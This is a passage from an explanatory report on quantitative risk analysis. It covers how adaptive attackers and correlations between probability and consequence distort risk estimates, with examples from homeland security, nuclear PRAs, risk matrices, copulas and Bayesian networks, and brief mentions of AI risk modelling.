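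The defender in this example can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting them to 200,000 at each. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose plan B, the better bet on the known odds, will protect B heavily. If the attacker can research plan B, protecting B heavily saves 540,000 lives on average, whereas protecting both targets lightly saves 576,000. The analyst would also expect 60,000 deaths after protecting B, but the correct figure is 180,000 because the attacker sometimes switches to plan A.

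An attacker might even learn from the defender's risk analysis. Brown and Cox imagine terrorists who read a ranking of five possible attacks and avoid the two that the defender considers most likely, because the defender may be ready for them. The ranking is then wrong because the terrorists read it. If they instead attempt whichever attack the defender thinks would work best, the ranking is right only because they followed it, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

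### When the record of past attacks misleads

A record of past attacks can also lead a defender to choose the wrong defence. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical record in which elite and ordinary attackers use two types of attack.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

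Type B works about twice as well as type A for each group. But type A appears four times as successful in the combined record, because elite attackers nearly always used it and ordinary attackers rarely did. A defender who sees only the combined record will defend against type A and expect anyone who switches to type B to succeed about 11 percent of the time. If all 1,100 type A attackers switched and each group succeeded at its type B rate, about 919 of them would succeed, compared with 505 before.

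The example depends on elite attackers mostly using the method that worked less well for them. If they knew these success rates and cared only about success, they would have switched already, so type A must have had another advantage, such as a lower cost. The 91 percent rate also comes from only 11 attacks. The example shows that a defence chosen from pooled data can increase the number of successful attacks, but not that this happens often.

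### The National Research Council's review

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used versions of the formula for both natural disasters and terrorism. At the request of Congress, a committee of outside experts reviewed six DHS models and methods in the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010).

The National Research Council committee judged the department's models of natural hazards to be near the state of the art. Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence works for those hazards because the chance of a storm hitting a town doesn't depend on the strength of its levee. Strengthening the levee may still increase the damage through the levee effect, which the committee also noted. For terrorism, the committee concluded that multiplying the three terms was not an adequate way to calculate risk. It recommended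 that the department write Risk = f(T, V, C) instead, which means only that risk depends on the three terms in some way that the analyst still has to work out.

The committee accepted that an analyst could, in principle, estimate conditional probability distributions for the three terms and multiply them. Its remaining objection was to feedback, in which a choice that affects one term changes the others. In the port example, which has this feedback, the product gives the right expected loss both before and after the new defences, but the analyst has to re-estimate the threats for the second calculation.

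The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the department, used a cruder method than the formula when it allocated security grants. It set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. In most programmes it gave threat a weight of 20 percent and consequence 80 percent. Consequence depended mainly on population, so the committee found that the calculation came close to ranking places by population. Because vulnerability was fixed at 1, a grant that made a target harder to attack could not lower the target's vulnerability score.

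### The case for attack probabilities

Ezell and colleagues defended the use of attack probabilities after a National Research Council committee had criticised the department's assessment of bioterrorism risk. They agreed that terrorists adapt, and proposed estimating probabilities for a baseline of current defences and terrorist capabilities, then reassessing them whenever the defences change. An analyst who did this for the port would get the correct saving of $20 million.

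They also argued that people communicate a judgement better with numbers than with words. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but State Department readers had understood something much lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

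Ezell and colleagues acknowledged that reassessment is difficult in practice because an analyst can seldom tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it. They therefore suggested showing decision makers both the baseline risk and the revised risk.

Brown and Cox objected to the claim that estimating probabilities for terrorism is not fundamentally different from estimating them for natural hazards. Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. They also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on expert judgement, which they said showed that forecasts of what other countries, combatants and leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than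 random guesses.

Brown and Cox's example supports only the weaker conclusion that it is a mistake to overlook the attacker's research. A defender who knows that the attacker can research plan B, but not what the research will find, can assign a probability of 0.6 to an attack with plan B and 0.4 to one with plan A. Those probabilities lead to the better choice of protecting both targets. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model the research with decision trees or game trees.

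Their objection is stronger when the defender does not know what the attacker can research. They then recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all sets of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. In their example, protecting only B could leave 342,000 expected deaths if the attacker can research both plans and prefers plan A when both would work, while protecting both targets never leaves more than 144,000 expected deaths.

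### Calculating the threat

An attacker-defender model calculates the threat instead of taking it as an input. For each defence plan, the analyst works out the attacker's best response and the loss it would cause, then chooses the plan with the smallest loss. In the port example, the loss is $100 million with no new defences, $80 million if the port gets all the money and $60 million if the two targets share it, so the analyst chooses the shared plan. Cox recommended two-level models like this in 2008.

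A third level can represent what happens after the attack. For example, the operators of a damaged power grid may be able to reroute electricity, so the consequence of losing a substation depends on the rest of the network and on how well they respond. The National Research Council reported that students at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown worked, had used such methods in more than 100 studies of networks such as power lines, water supplies and railways.

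An attacker may not always choose the best target. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, estimate the likelihood of each attack from its expected value to the attacker, so the likelihoods shift when defences change. A simple version makes the threat to each target proportional to the expected damage there. In the port example, the new defences would reduce the threat to the port from 0.56 to 0.2 and the expected loss from $91 million to $68 million, a saving of $23 million. Holding the original threats fixed would give a saving of $44 million. That overstates the saving about twofold instead of fourfold, because this attacker sometimes chose the station even before the port had new defences.

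All of these calculations depend on assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows. The National Research Council warned that terrorists may be trying to cause social disruption, which the department's analysts largely left out of their consequence estimates. If they are, a model in which the attacker maximises physical damage could predict the wrong target. The port example also fixes the number of attempts at one, but in some models of AI-assisted cybercrime, covered in a later section, the number of attacks rises with the profit. An attacker who never learns about the port's new defences will still attack it, so the saving is the $80 million that the fixed-threat calculation gave.

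## How wrong is an estimate that assumes independence?

The error depends on how strongly probability and consequence are related and on how much each varies. Let P be the probability of an event and C its expected consequence if it occurs. Both may vary across attackers, years, or the possibilities an analyst cannot rule out. The expected loss in each case is P × C, so the overall expected loss is the average of these products, E[PC]. An analyst who assumes independence instead calculates the product of the averages, E[P] × E[C].

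### The covariance formula

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time. It is the average of (P − E[P]) × (C − E[C]), and multiplying out the brackets gives

Cov(P, C) = E[PC] − E[P]E[C].

Rearranged, this is

E[PC] = E[P]E[C] + Cov(P, C).

Assuming independence means leaving out the last term. To see how much that matters, divide both sides by E[P]E[C]. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so

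E[PC] / (E[P]E[C]) = 1 + correlation × CV(P) × CV(C).

For the dam with the uninspected foundation, the probability of a breach and the damage each had a CV of 0.82, and they were perfectly correlated. The factor is therefore 1 + 0.82 × 0.82, or 1.67, which raises the engineer's estimate from $3 million to the correct $5.05 million. For the two groups of attackers, the factor is about 4.5. The chance of success had a CV of only 0.38, but the harm had a CV of 9.1 because one attempt in 101 could do a thousand times as much harm as any of the others.

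Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the error is at most the product of the two CVs. If both are 0.2, assuming independence changes the estimated expected loss by at most 4 percent. If either quantity is constant, there is no error. Even a strong correlation can therefore cause a fairly small error. In the bond data of Altman and colleagues, ignoring the correlation lowered the estimated expected loss by only about a tenth, because the loss given default varied much less, relative to its average, than the default rate did.

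### When the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude

Estimates of rare events are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Analysts commonly describe such quantities with a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. Suppose ln P and ln C are jointly normal, with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation r.

The mean of a lognormal quantity is exp(m + s²/2). The product of the two averages is therefore

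E[P]E[C] = exp(m₁ + m₂ + s₁²/2 + s₂²/2).

The logarithm of PC is the sum of the two logarithms, so it is also normal. Its mean is m₁ + m₂ and its variance is s₁² + s₂² + 2 r s₁ s₂. Applying the same rule for the mean gives

E[PC] = exp(m₁ + m₂ + s₁²/2 + s₂²/2 + r s₁ s₂) = E[P]E[C] × exp(r s₁ s₂).

The correction factor is exp(r s₁ s₂). The table shows it for equal values of s₁ and s₂. Dividing and multiplying the median by the factor in the second column gives the ends of a range that covers 90 percent of the distribution.

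| s₁ = s₂ | 90 percent range | r = −1 | r = −0.5 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 times either way | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| 1.0 | 5.2 times | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 12 times | 0.11 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 2.0 | 27 times | 0.02 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 55 |

An s of 1.5 would suit an analyst whose median probability is 1 in 1,000 and who thinks the probability could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 85. If the consequence is equally uncertain, the true expected loss is about three times the independent estimate when r is 0.5, and about a third of it when r is −0.5. With an s of 0.2, the same correlations change the expected loss by 2 percent.

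The formula works only when the probability is small. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so a median probability of 0.1 with an s of 1.5 implies a 6 percent chance that the probability is greater than 1.

An analyst also has to measure r on the logarithms. With s₁ = s₂ = 1.5, a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.08 between P and C. The independent estimate is then three times too high, even though −0.08 looks negligible. The covariance formula gives the same answer because it multiplies this small correlation by both CVs, which are each about 2.9.

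### Evidence that correlations can be ignored

Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules of thumb for when correlations can safely be ignored because a better estimate of them would add too little precision to be worth the effort. They worked with normal and lognormal inputs to environmental health assessments, where correlations can be hard to estimate. The formulas above give one such rule for the expected loss. An analyst can ignore the correlation if the product of the two CVs is small compared with the precision the decision needs.

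Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, found that the shape of the input distributions probably affects the result more than whether correlations are included. An example from Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, illustrates how much the shape can matter. Two factors are multiplied. The first lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, and nothing else is known about it. The second is lognormal with a median of 5 and a CV of 0.2. If the analyst treats every value of the first factor as equally likely, the product is below 1 about 15 percent of the time, but if that factor is in fact always 0.2, the product is below 1 half the time.

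Multiplying medians instead of means can cause as large an error as ignoring dependence. With s₁ = s₂ = 1.5, it makes the estimated expected loss 9.5 times too low even when P and C are independent, which is as large as the worst error from positive dependence in the same row of the table.

Life cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment* reports that leaving out correlations can make the spread of the results too wide or too narrow, but in some cases hardly affects the tools used for decisions.

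### Why the tails are more sensitive than the mean

In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004), Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues accept, citing Smith and colleagues, that assuming independence can still give roughly the right centre for a distribution. They warn that the spread, and especially the probability of extreme values, can still be badly wrong. The papers they cite for this warning include a 1995 study of extinction risks by Scott Ferson and Mark Burgman.

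One simulation multiplied two normally distributed quantities with means of 5 and 10, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.2. As the correlation went from −1 to 1, the mean of the product rose only from 48 to 52, as the covariance formula predicts, but the standard deviation rose from 2.9 to 20.5. When the factors move in opposite directions, a high value of one offsets a low value of the other, so the product varies little. The spread is much wider when they move together because high values multiply high values and low values multiply low values.

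Ferson's 1996 paper gives an example with two lognormal variables, A and B. A has a median of 2 and a coefficient of variation of 0.1, B has a median of 5 and a coefficient of variation of 0.2, and the analyst wants to know how often their product exceeds 14. In an assessment of a toxic chemical, A could be the dose a person receives and B the chemical's potency for that person.

| Correlation between the logarithms | Mean of A × B | Chance of exceeding 14 | Chance of exceeding 20 |
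|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10.0 | 0.03% | Practically zero |
| 0 (independent) | 10.2 | 6.5% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 10.5 | 13% | 1.0% |

Going from independence to perfect positive correlation raises the mean by 2 percent, doubles the chance of exceeding 14, and makes exceeding 20 about 11 times as likely. The error grows further out in the tail because a small increase in spread has a larger proportional effect there. In this example, an analyst could ignore the correlation when ranking options only by expected loss, but a regulator would need to account for it when estimating how often people exceed a dangerous level.

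If P and C are uncertain parameters of a single scenario, the tail of P × C describes how high the expected loss might be. It doesn't give the chance of an especially deadly accident, because that also depends on how much the harm varies between accidents.

Assuming independence can give the wrong tail probabilities even when the correlation is exactly zero. By the covariance formula, zero correlation guarantees that the product of the averages is the right expected loss, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. Ferson and colleagues consider two uncorrelated whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. The chance that their sum is below 14 is 12.5 percent if they are independent, but other uncorrelated patterns can make it zero or as high as about 40 percent.

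### Risk matrices that rank worse than chance

An assessor who uses a risk matrix doesn't multiply frequency by severity, but dependence between the two can still produce a bad ranking. In 2008 Cox published an example in which a matrix does worse than a coin toss. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) describe it in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* The matrix has two levels of frequency and two of severity. It rates a hazard as low risk if both are low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. In the example, every hazard's frequency equals the same constant minus its severity.

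Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" means above 0.5, and the constant is 0.75.

| Severity | Frequency | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

On this line, every medium hazard has a smaller product of frequency and severity than every low one. The product is largest in the middle of the line, where both are moderate, but the matrix classes both as low. Someone who used the matrix to decide whether a medium or a low hazard was worse would therefore always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

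A risk matrix misranks some hazards even when frequency and severity are independent. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post explaining Cox's argument, attributes this to the shape of the cells. Hazards with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, which cannot follow the edges of rectangular cells. If frequency and severity are independent and spread evenly over the two scales, the matrix above misranks about 17 percent of low–medium pairs, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

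A negative relationship does not by itself make a matrix fail. If the constant in the example is 1.25 instead of 0.75, the hazards in the middle of the line are high on both scales, and the matrix correctly ranks every medium hazard below every high one. Whether the matrix fails depends on where the cut-offs are relative to the hazards.

Cox, as quoted by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, accepted that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence are positively correlated, but warned that negative correlation "may be common in practice". Vatanpour and colleagues expect it to be common because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards, which makes those hazards rarer.

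The researchers tested for this problem using 1987–1996 data on 12 infections that people could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. Severity and frequency had a rank correlation of −0.81, but the matrix never rated one real infection above another that had a higher calculated risk. Its main fault was poor resolution, since its low-risk category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these had calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5 and were rated medium, while a real virus with a calculated risk of 3 was rated low. The researchers also assigned the severity scores by their own judgement, in steps of a factor of ten, so different scores could have changed the ranking.

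Cox also worked out rules for colouring a matrix so that, among other things, every hazard in the top category has a higher risk than every hazard in the bottom one. Eight to Late explains that these rules allow only one colouring of a matrix with three levels on each scale. The cells with the lowest frequency or the lowest severity are green, the cell highest on both is red, and the other three are yellow. This matrix can still misrank hazards in neighbouring categories. With cut-offs at one third and two thirds, a hazard with a severity of 1 and a frequency of 0.3 is green, while one with 0.4 on both scales is yellow, although its risk is about half as large.

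### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Often an analyst has reasonable estimates of probability and consequence but no evidence about how they are related. It is still possible to calculate how wrong the independent estimate could be. For two events with probabilities a and b, the chance that both happen must satisfy

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b).

The upper limit holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one of them, which is a + b − P(both), cannot exceed 1. These limits are called the Fréchet inequalities, after Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that no tighter limits are possible without information about the dependence.

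Ferson and colleagues apply them to a tank that a pump fills under pressure. A switch normally stops the pump when the tank is full. If the switch fails, a timer should cut the power after 60 seconds, so a failed switch bursts the tank only if this backup also fails. The switch fails once in 10,000 uses, and the backup fails slightly more often. If the failures are independent, both occur together about once in 60 million uses. But if whatever breaks the switch also breaks the backup, they could occur together once in 10,000 uses. With every other part included, the chance that the tank bursts is about 3.5 in 100,000 per use if all failures are independent, and between 3 and 14 in 100,000 if nothing is known about how they are related.

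The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds extend the inequalities from events to quantities by applying them to every possible pair of thresholds, such as "P is below 0.01 and C is below 100 deaths". E[PC] is largest when the highest probability is paired with the highest consequence, the second highest with the second highest, and so on, and smallest when the order of the consequences is reversed.

For lognormal quantities, the extremes correspond to r = −1 and r = 1. With s₁ = s₂ = 1.5, the true expected loss must therefore be between 0.11 and 9.5 times the independent estimate, whatever form the dependence takes. If an analyst can rule out negative dependence, the independent estimate itself becomes the lower limit.

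The tails need a separate calculation. In Ferson's lognormal example, the chance that A × B exceeds 14 is 6.5 percent if A and B are independent. Ferson uses a numerical method to show that it could be anywhere from zero to 25 percent, depending on how A and B are related. A simpler calculation gives a similar upper limit. A × B can exceed 14 only if A is above 2.32 or B is above 6.03, because 2.32 × 6.03 is just under 14. Those chances are 6.8 and 17.2 percent, so the chance that at least one happens is at most their sum, 24 percent, however A and B are related. Other pairs of cut-offs give a similar or higher total.

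That upper limit is nearly twice the 13 percent found under perfect positive correlation. Perfect correlation pairs the largest values of A with the largest of B, so some products are far above 14. More products can exceed 14 if, within the top 24 percent of each quantity, the largest values of A are paired with the smallest of B. No single correlation coefficient describes that pattern. Ferson cites his 1995 paper with Burgman for the point that trying every possible correlation coefficient does not reveal the full range of tail probabilities.

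Probability bounds analysis carries such limits through a whole calculation. For the probability that a quantity is below each value, the analyst draws an upper and a lower curve that enclose every curve consistent with the evidence. Each step of the calculation then produces a new pair of curves. The analyst can assume independence for some pairs of inputs and make no assumption about others. In the tank example, nearly all of the uncertainty came from not knowing how the switch and its backup were related. An analyst who knew that, but not how the main relay was related to them, would get a range of only 3.499 to 3.504 in 100,000.

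Ferson and colleagues argue that an analyst who has no evidence about dependence should assume nothing about it, rather than assume independence. The resulting limits can be too wide to help with a decision. With s₁ = s₂ = 1.5, the highest possible expected loss is 90 times the lowest, though reaching either end requires a perfect relationship that few analysts would believe in. Partial knowledge may not narrow the limits on extreme values much. In one of their examples, fixing the correlation at 0.5 left these limits almost as wide as before. But wide limits can be enough when the decision depends on a threshold. If an operator can tolerate a burst tank once in 5,000 uses, even the worst case of 14 in 100,000 is acceptable, and the operator doesn't need to find out how the failures are related.

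## How do risk models represent correlated parameters, and what does it cost?

An analyst who knows something about how two parameters are related can narrow the wide limits in the previous section by including that knowledge in the model. The simplest way is to use the same uncertain number in two places, and the most demanding is to build a joint distribution for all the parameters.

### Two valves with one failure rate

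Nuclear engineers ran into this problem early because a reactor contains many copies of the same part. *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*, a 1981 paper by George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan, describes it. Suppose a safety system fails only if two valves of the same type both fail to open. Engineers estimate each valve's failure probability from the same set of records on similar valves. If the records make these valves look more reliable than they are, the estimate is too low for both.

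Let X be the unknown failure probability, and suppose the valves fail independently once X is known. The chance that both fail is then X², and the analyst's best estimate is the mean of X². By the definition of variance,

E[X²] = (E[X])² + Var(X).

An analyst who treats the two valves' failure probabilities as independently uncertain gets (E[X])², which leaves out the variance and is therefore always too low.

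If X is lognormal, the previous section's correction factor, exp(r s₁ s₂), gives the size of the error. Both valves have the same failure probability, so r = 1 and both spreads equal s, the standard deviation of ln X. The mean of X² is therefore exp(s²) times (E[X])².

Nuclear engineers usually describe the spread by an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so an error factor of 10 means that exp(1.645 s) = 10, which gives s = 1.40. An analyst who ignores the dependence therefore understates the chance of a double failure by a factor of exp(1.40²), or about 7.

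For example, a valve with a median failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 100 has a mean of about 2.7 in 1,000. Squaring the mean gives 7 double failures per million demands, but the correct figure is 50. About 88 percent of that figure comes from the 5 percent chance that these valves fail more than 1 time in 100.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works through the same case in its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is the standard quantitative model of accidents at a nuclear plant. Using Apostolakis and Kaplan's data, the NRC finds that ignoring the dependence understates the mean by a factor of 2.7 and the variance by a factor of about 51.

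To represent correlated failure probabilities in a group of valves, a simulation can simply draw one probability on each trial and use it for every valve.

The NRC warns against confusing this dependence with common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a maintenance error, disables several components. Two valves can share an uncertain failure rate even if nothing physical connects them. A model may need to account for both effects separately.

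### When nuclear analysts can leave it out

Plant owners in the United States who want to change the terms of their licence can use a PRA to show that the change adds little risk. They compare mean values, such as the mean yearly frequency of core damage, with the numerical guidelines in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, revised in 2018. An understated mean could make an unacceptable change look acceptable. Under the guide, analysts should correlate the samples of events that share a parameter, but they can skip this if they show that it does not matter to the decision, for example because most of the important accident scenarios do not use the same parameter twice.

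In 2008 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, published rules of thumb for when the correlation matters. They depend on the error factor and on how much of the core damage frequency comes from failures of identical components. The table lists these rules beside the factor by which ignoring the correlation understates the mean probability that all the components fail. For lognormal failure rates, that factor is exp(s²) for two components and exp(3s²) for three.

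| Error factor | Understatement, two components | Share of risk that keeps the total error under 10% | Understatement, three components | Share of risk that keeps the total error under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | About 18% | 3.8 times | About 3% |
| 5 | 2.6 times | About 8% | 18 times | About 1% |
| 10 | 7.1 times | About 2% | About 360 times | Well under 1% |

Correcting for shared estimates raised the core damage frequency by less than 10 percent in several plant models that EPRI surveyed. The increase tends to be smaller where a plant has separate data for valves in different systems, because fewer valves then share one estimate. It also tends to be small because models usually include common-cause failures of similar components, which tend to add more to the calculated risk than the correction does.

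EPRI found that the effect can be significant in accidents where several valves rupture together and reactor coolant escapes into low-pressure pipes. Such a leak can carry radioactive material past the containment building, so the probability is most understated for an accident with unusually bad consequences. EPRI also cautions that the effect can be much greater for an estimated *change* in risk if the change mainly affects combinations of identical components.

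Ignoring the dependence can also remove scenarios from the model. A PRA contains so many combinations of failures that analysts usually discard those below a cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. Suppose a combination includes the failure of two identical valves with an error factor of 10, and its calculated frequency is 0.5 in a billion per year when the dependence is ignored. The analyst would discard this combination, even though its correct frequency is about 3.5 in a billion per year.

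The NRC notes that proving the dependence unimportant can take as much work as modeling it. Modeling it requires no new data, because the engineers already know which components' parameters they estimated from the same records.

### Reordering the samples

Using one random draw for two parameters works only when they are the same unknown number. An attack's chance of success and the damage it would do are different quantities that may be only partly related.

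Iman and Conover proposed a three-step method for representing correlated parameters in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1980) and published it as a journal article in 1982. They were helping to model how radioactive material might escape from storage in underground salt. The properties of the nearby rock affect how soon groundwater reaches the waste, so the model could not treat the two as independent.

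1. Draw the same number of values for each parameter from its own distribution.
2. Make a second table of the same size, filled with scores that have the correlations the analyst wants. For two parameters with correlation r, start with two independently shuffled columns of scores, A and B. Keep A as the first column and replace B with r × A + √(1 − r²) × B.
3. Rearrange each parameter's values to follow its column of scores, with the largest value in the row with the largest score, the second largest in the row with the second largest score, and so on.

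The method changes only which values occur together, so each parameter keeps exactly the distribution the analyst chose. The analyst specifies a rank correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of their size. A few enormous values therefore cannot dominate it, as they could the ordinary correlation in the previous section, which was only −0.08 despite a threefold error.

Iman and Conover tested the method on 15 inputs to the waste model, using 100 samples. Across the 105 pairs of inputs, the largest gap between the target and actual rank correlations was 0.036.

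A small example shows what the method leaves open. An analyst thinks an attack's chance of success is equally likely to be 1, 2, 10 or 40 percent, and that the damage if the attack succeeds is equally likely to be $1 million, $2 million, $10 million or $40 million. The averages are 13.25 percent and $13.25 million, so if the two are independent, the expected loss is $1.76 million per attempt.

Suppose the analyst wants a rank correlation of 0.8. With four samples, two of the arrangements that give exactly 0.8 are:

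| Chance of success | 1% | 2% | 10% | 40% | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, first arrangement | $1m | $2m | $40m | $10m | $2.01m |
| Damage, second arrangement | $2m | $1m | $10m | $40m | $4.26m |

The expected loss is twice as high in the second arrangement because the highest chance of success occurs with the greatest damage. A simulation with thousands of samples would average out the effects of chance pairings, but it would still need a rule for how often the extremes occur together. In Iman and Conover's method, the choice of scores sets that rule.

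aggregate's *The Iman-Conover Method*, part of the documentation for an insurance modelling package, compares three sets of scores on the same pair of distributions. All three gave a correlation of about 0.64, but the joint distributions had visibly different shapes. Normal scores gave the most natural-looking one. An analyst who knows only the separate distributions and the correlation has no evidence for preferring it.

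### Copulas and the tails

A copula makes the choice of pattern explicit. The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any joint distribution can be written as the separate distributions plus a function that joins them. For a probability P and a consequence C,

Pr(P ≤ p and C ≤ c) = K(F(p), G(c)),

where F(p) is the chance that P is at most p, G(c) is the chance that C is at most c, and K is the copula. The copula works only with percentiles. It specifies, for example, how often P is in its top 1 percent when C is in its own top 1 percent, whatever units they have.

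To sample from a Gaussian copula, the analyst draws two normal variables with correlation r and converts each to its percentile. The analyst then looks up the value of P at the first percentile and the value of C at the second. Iman and Conover's method with normal scores gives nearly the same result.

A t copula adds a step before the conversion to percentiles, in which the analyst divides both normal variables by the same random number. When that number is small, both variables move far from zero together, so extreme values tend to coincide. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how much this number varies, and lower settings make joint extremes more common.

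The table gives the chance that C is in its highest few percent when P is, with r = 0.5 in both copulas and four degrees of freedom in the t copula.

| Both parameters in their | Gaussian copula | t copula | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| Highest 1% | 13% | 29% | 1% |
| Highest 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 0.1% |
| Limit for ever more extreme values | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The last row is the coefficient of tail dependence. For a Gaussian copula it is zero at any correlation below 1, so P and C become almost unrelated at sufficiently extreme values. For the t copula it is about 8 percent even when r is 0.

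The two copulas may give similar estimates of a typical year's loss, but the choice between them matters more for estimates of extreme losses. *Economic Capital and the Aggregation of Risks Using Copulas* examines an insurer that sells several kinds of policy and needs capital to survive a very bad year. The capital it needs varies widely with the choice of copula.

Carey and Gordy found that default rates and loan losses were related mainly in bad years, which suggests tail dependence in only one direction. A t copula would be a poor fit because it links very good years as strongly as very bad ones. Other families, such as the Gumbel copula, link only the high extremes.

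### A shared cause in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network represents why two parameters move together, which a correlation does not. The network is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from causes (parents) to effects (children). The analyst gives each node a probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values.

In the attack example, the attacker's skill could be a parent of both the chance of success and the damage. Suppose half of all attempts come from skilled attackers. A skilled attacker has a 10 or 40 percent chance of success and would do $10 million or $40 million of damage. An unskilled attacker has a 1 or 2 percent chance of success and would do $1 million or $2 million of damage. Within each group, the two values of each parameter are equally likely, and the chance of success is independent of the damage.

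The analyst works out the expected loss one group at a time:

- Skilled attackers have an average chance of 25 percent and average damage of $25 million, which gives $6.25 million per attempt.
- Unskilled attackers have averages of 1.5 percent and $1.5 million, which gives about $0.02 million.
- The average over the two groups is $3.14 million.

Each of the four chances of success and each of the four damage figures still has a probability of one quarter, and the rank correlation is again exactly 0.8. But the expected loss is $3.14 million, between the $2.01 million and $4.26 million from the two arrangements of samples. The highest chance of success now occurs with the greatest damage half the time, instead of never or always.

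The network also gives the conditional consequence, which is the average damage given that an attack succeeds. A successful attack is evidence of skill, so it raises the probability that the attacker is skilled from 50 to 94 percent. This raises the average damage from $13.25 million to $23.7 million. Multiplying $23.7 million by the 13.25 percent chance of success gives $3.14 million again.

Representing the cause is especially useful for comparing two scenarios. If training or a new tool made half of the unskilled attackers as capable as the skilled ones, the analyst would change the share of skilled attackers from 50 to 75 percent, and the expected loss would rise to $4.69 million. In a model with only a correlation, the analyst would have to find new distributions for both parameters and probably a new correlation.

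This advantage depends on the diagram being correct. If skilled attackers also choose richer targets with better security, success and damage are related within each group too, and the network above is wrong. The missing arrow is an assumption of independence, although a reviewer can notice and question it more easily than a zero in a table of correlations.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend both Bayesian networks and copulas for modelling AI risks. They note that published attempts to quantify these risks tend to overlook dependence between events.

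### Forty-five correlations

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the risk of a type of attack from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. With seven stages, such a model has 10 uncertain parameters. These form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the analyst would need 45 correlations as well as the 10 distributions. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Murray and colleagues work, does not use copulas, for a reason given in a later section.

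The 45 correlations among the 10 parameters must also be consistent with each other. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. An expert who judged each pair separately might reasonably say 0.5 for A and C, but no three quantities can have those correlations. Similarly, 10 parameters cannot all have a correlation of −0.2 with one another, because the lowest value they can all share is −1/9.

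According to aggregate's documentation, the Iman–Conover method fails if the correlations are inconsistent, because the computer cannot do the matrix calculation that produces the scores. Software can find the nearest consistent set of correlations, but the analyst then uses values that nobody estimated.

If a single shared cause, such as skill, accounts for all the dependence, the analyst needs to judge only 10 numbers, each parameter's correlation with skill. Under a Gaussian copula, the correlation between any two parameters is the product of their correlations with the shared cause, so the correlations are always consistent with each other. Bayesian networks require many judgements when nodes have many parents. If four causes with three levels each affect the damage, the analyst has to describe the damage for 81 combinations.

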